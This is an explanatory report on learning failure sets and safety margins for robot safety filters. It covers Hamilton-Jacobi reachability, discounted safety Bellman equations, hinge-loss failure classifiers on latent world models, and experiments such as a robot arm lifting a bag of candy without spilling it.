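# Learning failure sets and safety margins from labels, demonstrations and language

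## What is a failure set, and why does it sometimes have to be learned?

In robotics, the failure set is the set of states that a robot's designers regard as unacceptable, such as a car touching a wall or a mug lying broken on the floor. It is the starting point for a safety filter, a program that monitors a robot's controller and overrides it before failure becomes unavoidable. Much of the theory behind these filters comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of optimal control. Given a failure set and a model of how the robot moves, this analysis computes a number for every state that shows whether the robot can still avoid failure from there. It also produces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that avoids failure wherever possible.

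The theory allows failure sets of any shape, but engineers have mostly used it to avoid collisions, because a collision is easy to write as a formula. Nobody has a usable formula for a spill, so researchers have begun learning the sets for failures like this from examples.

### A disc and a bag of candy

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) worked on both kinds of failure in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their easy case is a simulated car that must stay out of a disc on the floor with a radius of 0.5 metres. The car drives at a constant 1 metre per second, and every 0.05 seconds it either goes straight or turns left or right at 1.25 radians per second.

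A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment in enough detail to predict what any action will do. The car's state consists of its x and y coordinates, measured from the centre of the disc, and its heading. The failure set contains every state with x² + y² < 0.25, whatever the heading.

Reachability analysis needs this set in the form of a margin function, a real-valued function ℓ that is negative on the failure set and non-negative everywhere else. For the car, Nakamura and colleagues use

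ℓ(s) = x² + y² − 0.25.

The signed distance is a more common hand-made choice. Outside the failure set, it is the distance to the nearest failed state, and inside, it is minus the distance to the nearest state that has not failed. For the disc, it equals √(x² + y²) − 0.5. One metre from the centre, the first function is 0.75 and the signed distance is 0.5. At the centre, they are −0.25 and −0.5. Both functions change sign at the same place, so they describe the same failure set. Any number of other margin functions would do the same, but the signed distance is the one whose size is a distance in metres.

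Throughout this report, a negative margin means failure. Some papers use the opposite sign. For example, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) uses a positive margin for failure, which replaces every minimum with a maximum but makes no substantive difference.

The hard case is a robot arm that must handle an open bag of Skittles on a table without spilling any. The full state would have to include the position and speed of each piece of candy and the shape of the soft bag. The arm has no sensor for any of this. Its observations, meaning the raw data from its sensors, are pictures from one camera facing the scene and another on the wrist, and readings of the arm's own position.

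A formula could define spilling as some piece of candy lying outside the bag. This would work in a simulator, but on a real robot the formula depends on quantities that nobody can measure during operation. Nakamura and colleagues use a rule of this kind in another experiment, where an arm must lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. They count a block as fallen once it leans to within 1 radian of the ground, but they read the angle from the simulator, which a real robot cannot do. Even with perfect measurements of the candy and bag, an engineer would need a model of how gripper, bag, candy and table push against one another, which Nakamura and colleagues regard as extremely difficult to design.

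Yet anyone can see from the camera picture whether there is candy on the table. A learned classifier is well suited to a failure like this, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify.

### Latent states and world models

A safety filter has to predict what the robot's actions will lead to, so it needs more than a classifier on pictures. Nakamura and colleagues make these predictions with a world model, which has two learned parts. An encoder turns the current observation and the model's prediction from the previous step into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A transition model takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state. Both parts learn from recordings of observations and actions, for instance by reconstructing the camera pictures from z, and neither ever needs the true state.

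The recordings for the car were 2,000 drives with random steering, and each observation consisted of a 128-by-128-pixel image and the heading. The simulation experiments used latent states of 544 numbers, while the car's true state has three. The failure set becomes a region in this latent space, {z : ℓ(z) < 0}, where ℓ is a small neural network that has to be trained.

The filter's behavior then depends on what the recordings contain. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on drives that contained no right turns, the resulting filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn would have saved the car. That error makes the filter too cautious. Recordings that contain no failures are more worrying, because a filter cannot protect against an outcome that its world model cannot predict. The recordings therefore have to include some actual spills.

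### Why the unsafe set is larger than the failure set

Suppose the arm grips the bag by its closed end and yanks it upwards, and the candy starts sliding towards the opening. No failure has happened yet, because none of the candy has reached the table, but the arm can no longer prevent one, even by slowing down or tilting the bag back.

That moment belongs to the unsafe set but not to the failure set. Fisac's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), define the failure set as the states that are themselves unacceptable, and the unsafe set as the states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. The unsafe set contains the failure set, because a system that has already failed can no longer avoid failure. Control theorists also call the unsafe set the backward reachable set or tube, since it is found by working backwards in time from failure. The states outside it form the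 safe set, or viability kernel.

For the car, we can calculate how much the two sets differ. At 1 metre per second and 1.25 radians per second, the tightest circle it can drive has a radius of 0.8 metres. A car heading straight for the centre of the disc misses it only if the centre of that turning circle is at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 metres from the centre of the disc. By Pythagoras, the car must therefore start its tightest turn at least √(1.3² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.02 metres from the disc's centre. At 0.9 metres the margin is 0.56, which looks comfortable, but the car can no longer avoid the disc. A car at the same spot facing the other way is in no danger, so the unsafe set depends heavily on the heading, unlike the failure set.

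The gap also appears in learned systems. In the block-lifting task, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a sequence of actions known to end badly. Their failure classifier responded only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over completely, but the computed unsafe set already included the state at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the same gap on humanoid robots and calls it the predictive horizon. It runs from the first frame that a learned safety value classes as beyond recovery to the frame of the actual fall or collision.

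A person (or a model standing in for one) therefore only has to identify the failure set, by looking at what has already happened. Whether a half-lifted bag can still be saved is much harder to judge from a picture, so it is computed instead.

### The safety value

The computation centres on the safety value function V. For a state s it is

V(s) = max over policies π of the minimum over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t),

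where s_0 = s and the later states s_1, s_2, … are those the robot passes through when it follows π. For each policy, one follows the trajectory for ever and notes the lowest margin along it. The policy with the best such low point determines V. If V(s) is negative, then even the best policy passes through the failure set at some time, so s is unsafe. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, a paper on filters that several types of robot can share, still start from this same definition. Many authors add an opponent who picks the worst possible disturbance at each step, which the formulas here leave out.

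The minimum separates this from ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a sum of rewards. In a sum, a hundred good steps can make up for one terrible one. The minimum depends only on the worst step, so a robot that spills the candy once scores no better for having held the bag steadily before.

Nobody can search through all policies and all future times directly. But the lowest margin on a trajectory is always the smaller of two numbers, the margin right now and the lowest margin from the next step onwards. The robot's next action has no influence on the first number, and if the robot acts well from then on, the second is the safety value of the next state. With f(s, a) for the state that follows when the robot takes action a in s, this gives the safety Bellman equation:

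V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

In each state s, the safety policy chooses the safest action, which is the one that attains the maximum. Programs often learn the action-value Q(s, a) instead of V(s). Q(s, a) is the safety value when the robot first takes action a and then acts as safely as it can, and V(s) is the maximum of Q(s, a) over all actions. In latent space the equation has the same form, with z in place of s and the world model's prediction in place of f, and with an average over the predictions if they are random.

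### The recursion on a chain of five states

A toy version of the bag, with invented margins, is small enough to solve by hand. From "at rest" the arm can wait or start a slow lift. From the slow lift it can set the bag down again or yank it. After a yank, the candy slides and then falls out, whatever the arm does. We start with V = ℓ and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation to all five states at once until the values stop changing.

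| State | Possible next states | ℓ, the starting guess for V | After one sweep | After two sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bag at rest | 1 or 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2. Slow lift | 1 or 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Bag yanked upwards | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4. Candy sliding out | 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5. Candy on the table | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first sweep, the value of state 4 drops to −1, the minimum of its own margin, 1, and the value of state 5, −1. The update for state 3 still uses the old value of state 4, so state 3 only falls to 1 in this sweep and drops to −1 in the second. State 2 also has a bad successor, but the arm can choose between two options there. The better option has value 4, so the value of state 2 is the minimum of 3 and 4, which is 3. The values do not change in a third sweep.

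Only state 5 has a negative margin, so the failure set is {5}. States 3, 4 and 5 have negative values, so the unsafe set is {3, 4, 5}. The column for ℓ was the only information about failure that anyone had to supply. In state 2, the safety policy sets the bag down.

### Why a discount came in

The starting guess in that example mattered. If every row had started at −5, the first sweep would have left the table unchanged, because the minimum of −5 and any of these margins is −5. The Bellman equation would hold in all five rows, but even a bag at rest would be classified as unable to avoid failure. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that, more generally, if the margins lie between −L and L, every constant below −L solves the equation.

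Starting from ℓ, as above, avoids this on a grid, but grids only work for small problems. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five continuous state variables, because memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the car needs a million points, and a latent state of 544 numbers would need 10^1088. For problems of that size, researchers use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that approximates V, and the network starts from more or less arbitrary values.

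The usual guarantee that reinforcement learning converges relies on the update being a contraction, which means that applying it to any two guesses for V multiplies the largest difference between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. Repeated updates then lead from every starting guess to the same unique solution. The plain safety update is not a contraction, because taking a minimum with ℓ(s) or a maximum over actions never increases the largest difference between two guesses but may leave it unchanged.

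Akametalu and colleagues obtained a contraction by discounting, so that margins far in the future count for less. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, with several of the same authors, then showed how a contraction of this kind opens the safety problem to standard learning algorithms, and tested it on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. The form that later work took over from them is the discounted safety Bellman equation:

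V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) },

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues explain such a factor as a probability. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends on the spot and only the present margin counts; with probability γ it goes on and the plain rule applies. Since the unknown V now appears only inside a term multiplied by γ, the difference between any two guesses shrinks by at least that factor in each sweep. If γ is 0.9 and state 5 of the chain starts at the wrong value −5, the next values are −4.6 and −4.24, and they keep closing in on −1.

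Discounting distorts V somewhat, and the distortion disappears only as γ approaches 1. Chen and colleagues object that γ controls both stability and accuracy, which should be separate, since training is stable because γ is below 1 but accurate only to the extent that γ is close to 1. They propose looking ahead a random number of steps, with one parameter for stability and another for accuracy. The discounted equation is still widely used. Tabbara and colleagues train with it, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to learn the task and the safety constraint together.

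### The filter, and where the margin comes from

Once V and the safety policy are available, the simplest safety filter switches between two controllers. It lets the task policy (or a human operator) act as long as V at the predicted next state stays above a threshold, and otherwise executes the safety policy's action. In theory the threshold can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in the block-lifting simulation and 0.3 on the real arm because a learned V is never exact.

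Only ℓ and the world model are specific to candy. The equations accept any bounded margin function, good or bad, and compute the unsafe set for that margin. If ℓ misses a kind of spill, the filter will not intervene to prevent it. The filter's safety therefore depends heavily on where ℓ comes from.

Labels are the most direct source. People go through recorded pictures and mark the ones that show a failure, as Nakamura and colleagues did by hand for the candy bag. They suggest that a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, could do this marking instead. Another source is demonstrations, which may contain no failures, and the learner has to infer the failure set from what competent operators consistently avoid. A person can also give the robot a single example image of what must not happen, or describe it in a sentence.

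People can seldom easily supply a distance to failure in these ways. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, note that it is far easier to say whether a picture shows a failure than to quantify how close the robot is to one. A yes-or-no label gives the sign of ℓ for that picture but not its magnitude.

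## How is a failure classifier trained from labelled images?

Since a label gives only the sign of the margin, the obvious tool is a classifier. This is a small neural network that outputs a positive number for safe frames and a negative number for failed ones, and its output then serves as ℓ. Nakamura and colleagues built all their filters this way, in five steps:

1. Record trajectories (sequences of observations and actions), some of which contain failures.
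2. Train the encoder and the transition model on the recordings.
3. Label the frames as safe or failed.
4. Fit the classifier, which takes a frame's latent state as its input.
5. Compute V and the safety policy by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as the margin.

In the last step, learning takes place inside the world model, so the robot does not move. Each imagined run starts from the latent state of a randomly chosen recorded frame, because an arbitrary latent state might not correspond to any image. In the car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues stopped these runs after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recordings.

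### The hinge loss

The classifier learns by minimising a two-sided hinge loss:

L = average over safe frames of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failed frames of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)},

where z is the latent state of a frame and δ is a positive constant. A safe frame costs nothing once its output reaches δ, and a failed frame costs nothing once its output is down to −δ. Short of that, the cost grows in proportion to the shortfall. With δ = 0.5, a value picked for illustration, three sample outputs cost the following:

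| Output ℓ(z) | Cost if the label is "safe" | Cost if the label is "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose the first two frames are labelled "safe" and the third is labelled "failure". All three outputs have the correct sign, but the loss is (0 + 0.3)/2 + 0.2 = 0.35. It reaches zero only when the second output rises to 0.5 and the third falls to −0.5.

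Without δ, the network could output zero for every frame and have no loss. With δ, outputting zero everywhere gives a loss of 2δ. No other constant output gives a lower loss, because a constant that reduces the loss on the safe frames increases it at least as much on the failed ones.

The loss averages over safe and failed frames separately, so both classes carry equal weight even when one is rarer. If 990 of 1,000 frames are safe, one failed frame counts as much as 99 safe ones.

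The loss is flat beyond δ, so two equally safe frames may get outputs of 1 and 20. In the manipulation experiments, Nakamura and colleagues therefore use tanh to map the output to between −1 and 1 before computing V.

### Training the classifier with the world model or after it

Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model for the car and the blocks, but trained it after the world model for the candy bag. Training it afterwards is more convenient because the world model stays unchanged and people can label a smaller part of the recordings. But the classifier can only use the information the encoder has kept, and an encoder that learned to predict or reconstruct images may have dropped a small detail that matters for safety.

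Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, train the classifier and the world model jointly. The hinge loss adjusts the whole world model, including the encoder, which in theory forces the latent state to keep the information the classifier needs.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested whether joint training helps. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze that contains a block at a random position. The block appears only in the camera images. An action is labelled a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. This label is closer to one for the unsafe set than for the failure set, because it depends on whether braking can still prevent a collision.

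Mootz and colleagues compared three classifiers. The first used a world model whose training was already finished, the second used a world model that was also trained on the labels, and the third used its own encoder, trained only on the labels. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would miss about 2% of hazards.

| How the labels are used | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block that were accepted | Reachable goals reached |
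|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels added to the world model's training | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on the labels | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all its runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

To find out why the first two designs did so badly, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The classifier on the finished world model distinguished none of the pairs, the jointly trained one distinguished 10%, and the one with a separate encoder distinguished 86%. The images showed where the block was, but the world model's latent state had lost this information, and adding the labels to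 the training recovered little of it.

This evidence comes from a single environment, with one training run for each of the first two designs. Mootz and colleagues tried only one weight for the label loss, and a higher one might have helped. Their filter also evaluates one action at a time. The separate encoder would need its own transition model to compute V as Nakamura and colleagues do.

### Three experiments, two of them with perfect labels

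The three experiments of Nakamura and colleagues differ in who supplied the labels:

| | Car | Blocks | Candy bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation | Real robot arm |
| Recordings | 2,000 random drives | Runs of the task policy, plus 200 demonstrations under human control | 1,000 random trajectories, 150 clean lifts, 150 lifts with spills |
| Source of the labels | Simulator | Simulator | The lead author, by hand |
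| Classifier | 2 layers, trained with the world model | 3 layers, trained with the world model | 2 layers, trained afterwards |

The car has only three state variables, so Nakamura and colleagues could compute the true V on a grid and check the learned one against it. They also trained a "privileged" filter with access to the true state and the exact margin. The image-based filter's learned V had the correct sign for 97.6% of states, compared with 98.0% for the privileged filter. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.984 and 0.987 respectively. These results measure the whole pipeline that produces V, not the classifier alone.

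They also treat "safe", the majority class, as the class to be detected. With "unsafe" as that class, the same figures give F1 scores of about 0.95 and 0.96. However, the image-based filter made fewer of the dangerous errors, wrongly classing 0.3% of all states as safe, compared with 1.1% for the privileged filter. When Nakamura and colleagues started the car in 250 states from which it could still avoid the disc, the image-based safety policy kept it safe in 240 cases and the privileged one in 246.

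In the block task, the task policy was trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for knocking blocks over, but it still knocked blocks over in 18 of 50 test runs (36%). With the filter, this happened in 10 runs (20%), and the share of runs in which the arm lifted its block without an accident rose from 64% to 80%. With so few runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The candy bag experiment is the only one with human labels. The labeller marked one frame in each trajectory, and earlier frames counted as safe and later ones as failed. One mark per trajectory is enough because spilled candy stays on the table. Labelling the 1,300 trajectories took about two and a half hours, or about seven seconds each.

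To test the filter, Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately bad task policy to imitate 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. In these demonstrations, the opening was sealed on the inside so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single Skittle. A good policy dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter did not interfere with it.

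The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the transition model caused these failures, because the M&M's bags are stiffer than the Skittles bags in the recordings. If so, better labels would not have prevented the spills.

We can learn little from this about labelling errors, because the simulator applied its rule without mistakes and the hand labels came from one person. Nakamura and colleagues report no second set of hand labels for comparison.

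### Earlier critics that learned from a 0/1 signal

Robots learned about safety from yes-or-no signals before latent safety filters existed. In SQRL, a method that Srinivasan and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network called a safety critic estimates the risk of a violation. It learns from a signal c, which is 1 at a step where the robot violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. Training moves the estimated risk of an action towards

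c + (1 − c) γ × (risk of the next action in the next state).

If a violation is certain to happen k steps from now, the risk is γ^k. The risk therefore combines how likely a violation is with how soon it will come. It has no natural boundary like V's at zero, so an engineer has to choose a threshold.

Nakamura and colleagues ran SQRL on the block task with the same world model and failure classifier as their own latent safety filter, so the labels cannot explain any difference in results. With SQRL's risk threshold at 0.1, the blocks fell in 28% of runs and the arm left the task unfinished in 4%. At 0.05, the blocks fell in 22% of runs, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70%. With the latent safety filter, the blocks fell in 20% of runs and the arm left the task unfinished in none.

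The paper concludes that SQRL is extremely sensitive to its threshold. It reports only one threshold, 0.4, for its own filter in this task, so the comparison does not show that the filter is less sensitive.

### Which vision features to build on

For the candy bag, Nakamura and colleagues used DINOv2 as the encoder, a vision network that had already learned general features from a large image collection. They kept it frozen, meaning they did not train it further. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the choice of such a network matters.

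Two forms of DINOv2 were tested, one with a vector for every patch of the image and one with a single summary vector. The other pretrained encoders were VC-1, trained on robot and everyday images, R3M, trained on first-person video, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. For comparison, one network was trained from scratch along with the world model and another purely on the safety task.

Tabbara and colleagues trained the classifiers in four simulated environments on labels from the simulator, using a hinge loss and an extra penalty that smooths the boundary. They scored each classifier by the correlation of its output with the true distance to failure, or with the failure labels where the simulator gave no distance.

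For a car seen from above, almost any features worked well enough. Frozen ResNet-50 reached a correlation of 0.974 and frozen VC-1 reached 0.958. The choice of features mattered far more for a car following another through simulated traffic, with a camera behind the windscreen. There, the DINOv2 summary vector reached 0.238 when frozen and 0.600 after fine-tuning, which means training the vision network further on the safety task. Fine-tuning lowered VC-1's correlation from 0.556 to 0.428.

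A better classifier did not reliably lead to a better filter. In one task, a humanoid robot must put an apple into a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. The table gives the results for this task when the vision network was trained along with the classifier or filter, including the number of failed states the robot passed through per run.

| Vision features | Classifier's correlation with the labels | Failed states per run, with the filter |
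|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 5.30 |
| R3M | 0.542 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the world model | 0.517 | 8.10 |
| Trained only on the safety task | 0.494 | 2.82 |
| VC-1 | 0.489 | 1.74 |
| DINOv2, summary vector | 0.449 | 0.42 |
| No filter | – | 4.98 |

The classifier with the highest correlation in the table had a filter that did slightly worse than no filter, while the one with the lowest correlation had the best filter. DINOv2 with all its patch vectors also had one of the best classifiers, but its filter still left 4.62 failed states per run. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that its latent state of about 75,000 numbers is too large for V to be learned well. Another possible reason is that a correlation averages over all frames, whereas V depends on the lowest margin along a trajectory, so large errors on a few frames can badly distort V.

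V was computed from a learned classifier only in the humanoid task. The other filter tests used the true distance from the simulator, so they compare how well the features suit learning V but do not show how classifier errors affect V.

Fine-tuning reduced the number of failed states in 16 of 18 comparisons, but it often made the robot too cautious. In a navigation task, the robot using the filter with R3M features reached its goal in 86% of runs when R3M was frozen and in only 32% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changes the latent states, so the old transition model no longer fits them.

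### Rare failures and the cost of labels

Robots rarely fail in normal operation, so accuracy is a misleading measure of a failure classifier. In the maze data of Mootz and colleagues, only 16.8% of the actions are hazards, even though the ball moves at random in a cramped space. A classifier that labelled every action "safe" would be 83.2% accurate but detect no hazards. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes the same problem in monitors of sensor readings from machines such as drones. The hinge loss gives more weight to the failures in the recordings, but it cannot add kinds of failure that the recordings lack.

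Researchers therefore cause failures on purpose. Nakamura and colleagues had to stage 150 spills for the candy bag, though collecting failures for the car took no special effort because the disc covers about a fifth of its driving area. In *CrossSafe*, which computes the margin as a distance instead of learning it, Tabbara and colleagues placed an obstacle directly in the robot's path with probability 0.7 during training.

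When real failures are expensive, a world model can generate videos of them. *FailureGen* (2026) takes a recorded failure, such as a reel falling outside its bin in a factory task, and produces similar failures in other scenes. The labels describe what each video shows, which may differ from the failure the generator was supposed to produce. A filter can remove clips with implausible physics. A safety filter trained on such clips would depend on the generator getting the physics right where real data is scarcest.

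It is still unclear how many labels a safety filter needs. Nakamura and colleagues labelled all their candy trajectories and do not report results with fewer. The closest evidence comes from failure detectors, which raise an alarm but do not compute a safe action. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) studies detectors for robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions. It counts a robot as failing once the robot stops making meaningful progress, for example because it has missed an object or got stuck.

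Many earlier detectors learned from one label per trajectory, which marks every frame of a failed run as a failure, even those before anything went wrong. In this report's terms, those early frames are false failures. Labelling each frame avoids this problem but takes much more work, so Ma and colleagues labelled frames in only 15% of the trajectories from three training tasks, or at most about two dozen trajectories per policy.

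They first trained the detector without human labels, on warning signs such as jerky or frozen movements. They then labelled the trajectories on which its predictions were least certain. On tasks outside its training data, the detector scored a failing frame from the policy π0 higher than a normal one 90.5% of the time. Labelling randomly chosen trajectories instead gave 78.3%, and using the warning signs alone gave 30.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

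Choosing the trajectories carefully did not always improve the results. For another policy, OpenVLA, the same detector reached 63.0% with the selected trajectories and 63.9% with random ones.

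## How does a yes-or-no classifier become a signed margin?

The hinge loss trains a classifier to give outputs with the correct sign, but it barely constrains their size. This is harmless when the dynamics are predictable and there is no discounting. The size matters when the computation averages over random outcomes or uses a discount factor, or when a filter has to compare several safe actions.

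### When only the sign counts

Let φ be a continuous, strictly increasing function with φ(0) = 0. Replacing ℓ with φ(ℓ) doesn't change the failure set, because φ(ℓ) is negative exactly where ℓ is.

The unsafe set also stays the same. The undiscounted V involves only a minimum over time and a maximum over policies. Because φ is increasing, applying it before or after taking a minimum or maximum gives the same result. The new safety value is therefore φ(V(s)), which has the same sign as V(s), and the safest action in each state does not change.

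We can even discard the margin's size and keep only +1 for safe states and −1 for failures. The unsafe set also stays the same under this change, because whether a trajectory enters the failure set does not depend on how negative the margin gets there. But the safety policy gets worse, because all actions that keep the robot out of the unsafe set now tie at +1 and all the others tie at −1.

The invariance fails when transitions are random. Many world models predict a range of possible next states, and the Bellman equation then averages V over them. Suppose an action leads to failure with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a permanently safe state with margin 1. With a failure margin of −1, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the action counts as safe. Changing the failure margin to −10 lowers the average to 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the same action counts as unsafe.

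More generally, let every safe state have margin 1 and every failure state margin −c, and let p be the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve. Without a discount, V = 1 − (1 + c)p, which is negative only if p exceeds 1/(1 + c). The size of the failure margin therefore sets a tolerance for risk, even though nobody chose it. This tolerance is 50% for a classifier with outputs of ±1, and lowering it to 1% would require c = 99.

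In their original paper on latent safety filters, Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled outcomes instead of the average. That would restore the invariance for any given set of samples, since the worst outcome is another minimum. One can also define safety by the probability of failure. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) studies the set of states from which some policy avoids failure with probability 1. This set does not depend on the size of ℓ, but it is a strict standard for a learned world model, which may predict a small chance of failure almost everywhere.

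### Why the size matters under a discount

The discounted Bellman equation adds (1 − γ)ℓ(s) to the value of each state. A robot that can no longer avoid failure therefore still gets some credit for being safe now, and large enough margins can outweigh the coming failure.

The five-state chain with the candy bag shows the effect. Multiplying its positive margins by ten, while leaving the failure at −1, is an increasing rescaling that fixes zero. Without a discount, states 3, 4 and 5 are unsafe in both versions. With γ = 0.9, the result depends on the version:

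| State | Original ℓ | V with γ = 0.9 | Rescaled ℓ | V with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bag at rest | 4 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Slow lift | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 3. Bag yanked upwards | 2 | −0.52 | 20 | 2.09 |
| 4. Candy sliding out | 1 | −0.8 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5. Candy on the table | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the rescaled margin, state 4 has the value 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · (−1) = 0.1. Because this is positive, a filter with a threshold of zero would not intervene, and the candy would slide out.

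For a classifier with outputs of ±1, we can work out exactly how far ahead V gives a warning. Let ℓ be +1 on safe states and −1 on a failure that lasts for ever, and consider a doomed state from which the robot can postpone failure by k steps at most. Write V_k for its value. At the failure itself, V_0 = −1. One or more steps before it, the next value is always below the present margin of 1, so the equation becomes

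V_k = (1 − γ) + γ V_{k−1}.

Rearranging gives 1 − V_k = γ(1 − V_{k−1}). The gap between V and 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by a factor of γ with every step away from failure. Hence

V_k = 1 − 2γ^k.

This is negative only while γ^k is greater than ½. With γ = 0.99, that holds for up to 68 steps, and with γ = 0.9, for only 6. Every doomed state further from failure than that has a positive value, so it looks safe.

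The formula also connects V with SQRL, which estimates the risk as γ^k when failure is certain to occur in k steps. If the same policy chooses the later actions in both, the safety value of a ±1 classifier is 1 minus twice that risk. A safety value of zero therefore corresponds to a risk of 0.5, and is no more natural a boundary than that threshold.

If failure has the value −c instead of −1, the same steps give V_k = 1 − (1 + c)γ^k. A filter with threshold ε, which intervenes when V falls below ε, then recognises a doomed state as long as

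k < ln((1 + c)/(1 − ε)) / ln(1/γ).

The table gives the largest such k when all safe margins equal 1. The last column uses the discount factor from the experiments described below.

| Failure value | Filter threshold ε | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| −1 | 0 | 6 | 68 | 138 |
| −10 | 0 | 22 | 238 | 478 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 60 | 120 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 11 | 119 | 240 |

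Making failure more negative helps, but only logarithmically. Raising γ helps much more.

Whether 6 steps of warning are enough depends on the robot. If the simulated car that must stay out of the disc begins its tightest turn just too late, it touches the disc after about 0.73 seconds, or between 14 and 15 time steps. With γ = 0.9 and outputs of ±1, V is negative only for the last 6 of those steps, which is too late for the safety policy to keep the car out. A threshold of 0.6 would extend the warning to 15 steps, and γ = 0.99 would cover the whole manoeuvre without a threshold.

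Engineers usually justify a positive threshold by the errors in a learned V, but the threshold also corrects some of this distortion. If V were exact and the classifier's outputs were exactly ±1, the threshold would cause no false alarms, because every truly safe state would have the value 1. In practice, a high threshold does cause them. Distant doomed states have values close to 1, so a small learning error can make them indistinguishable from safe states. With a graded margin, safe states near the failure set also have low values, so the filter may stop the robot there unnecessarily.

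Some other ways of discounting preserve the sign. For problems in which the robot must also reach a goal, *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves that its value function has the same zero level for every discount. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reports well-aligned zero levels in a numerical test with a double integrator, a point mass that accelerates along a line.

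For avoiding failure, *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a simple discount that multiplies the margin k steps ahead by γ^k before taking the minimum. A state that cannot avoid failure then always has a negative value. But with γ = 0.9 and a failure value of −1, a failure 50 steps away contributes only −0.005, and a neural network can easily get the sign of such a small number wrong.

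Training with one-step updates can also make warnings late. Chen and colleagues used such updates to train a discounted safety value for simulated humanoid robots, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. In three tasks, it gave only about 22% of the longest possible warning time. A one-step version without that discount gave 22% to 26%, while versions with updates spanning many steps gave 98% or more. In these tasks, the slow spread of information through one-step updates probably delayed warnings more than the discount did.

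### Why a steep classifier cannot rank actions

A filter that only switches between two controllers needs V to be on the correct side of a threshold. Switching can be clumsy, though. When the candy-bag filter takes over, it may stop a dangerous lift and then never let the arm finish the task.

A control barrier function (CBF) allows gentler corrections. This is a function that is positive on a set of safe states and comes with a rule about how quickly it may fall from one step to the next. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues use the learned action-value Q for this purpose. Their filter, LatentCBF, accepts an action a in latent state z if

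Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, a_safe) − ε),

where a_safe is the safety policy's action and α lies between 0 and 1. From the acceptable actions, the filter chooses the one closest to what the task policy wanted. If ε = 0, α = 0.85 and the safest action scores 0.8, any action with a score of at least 0.68 will do.

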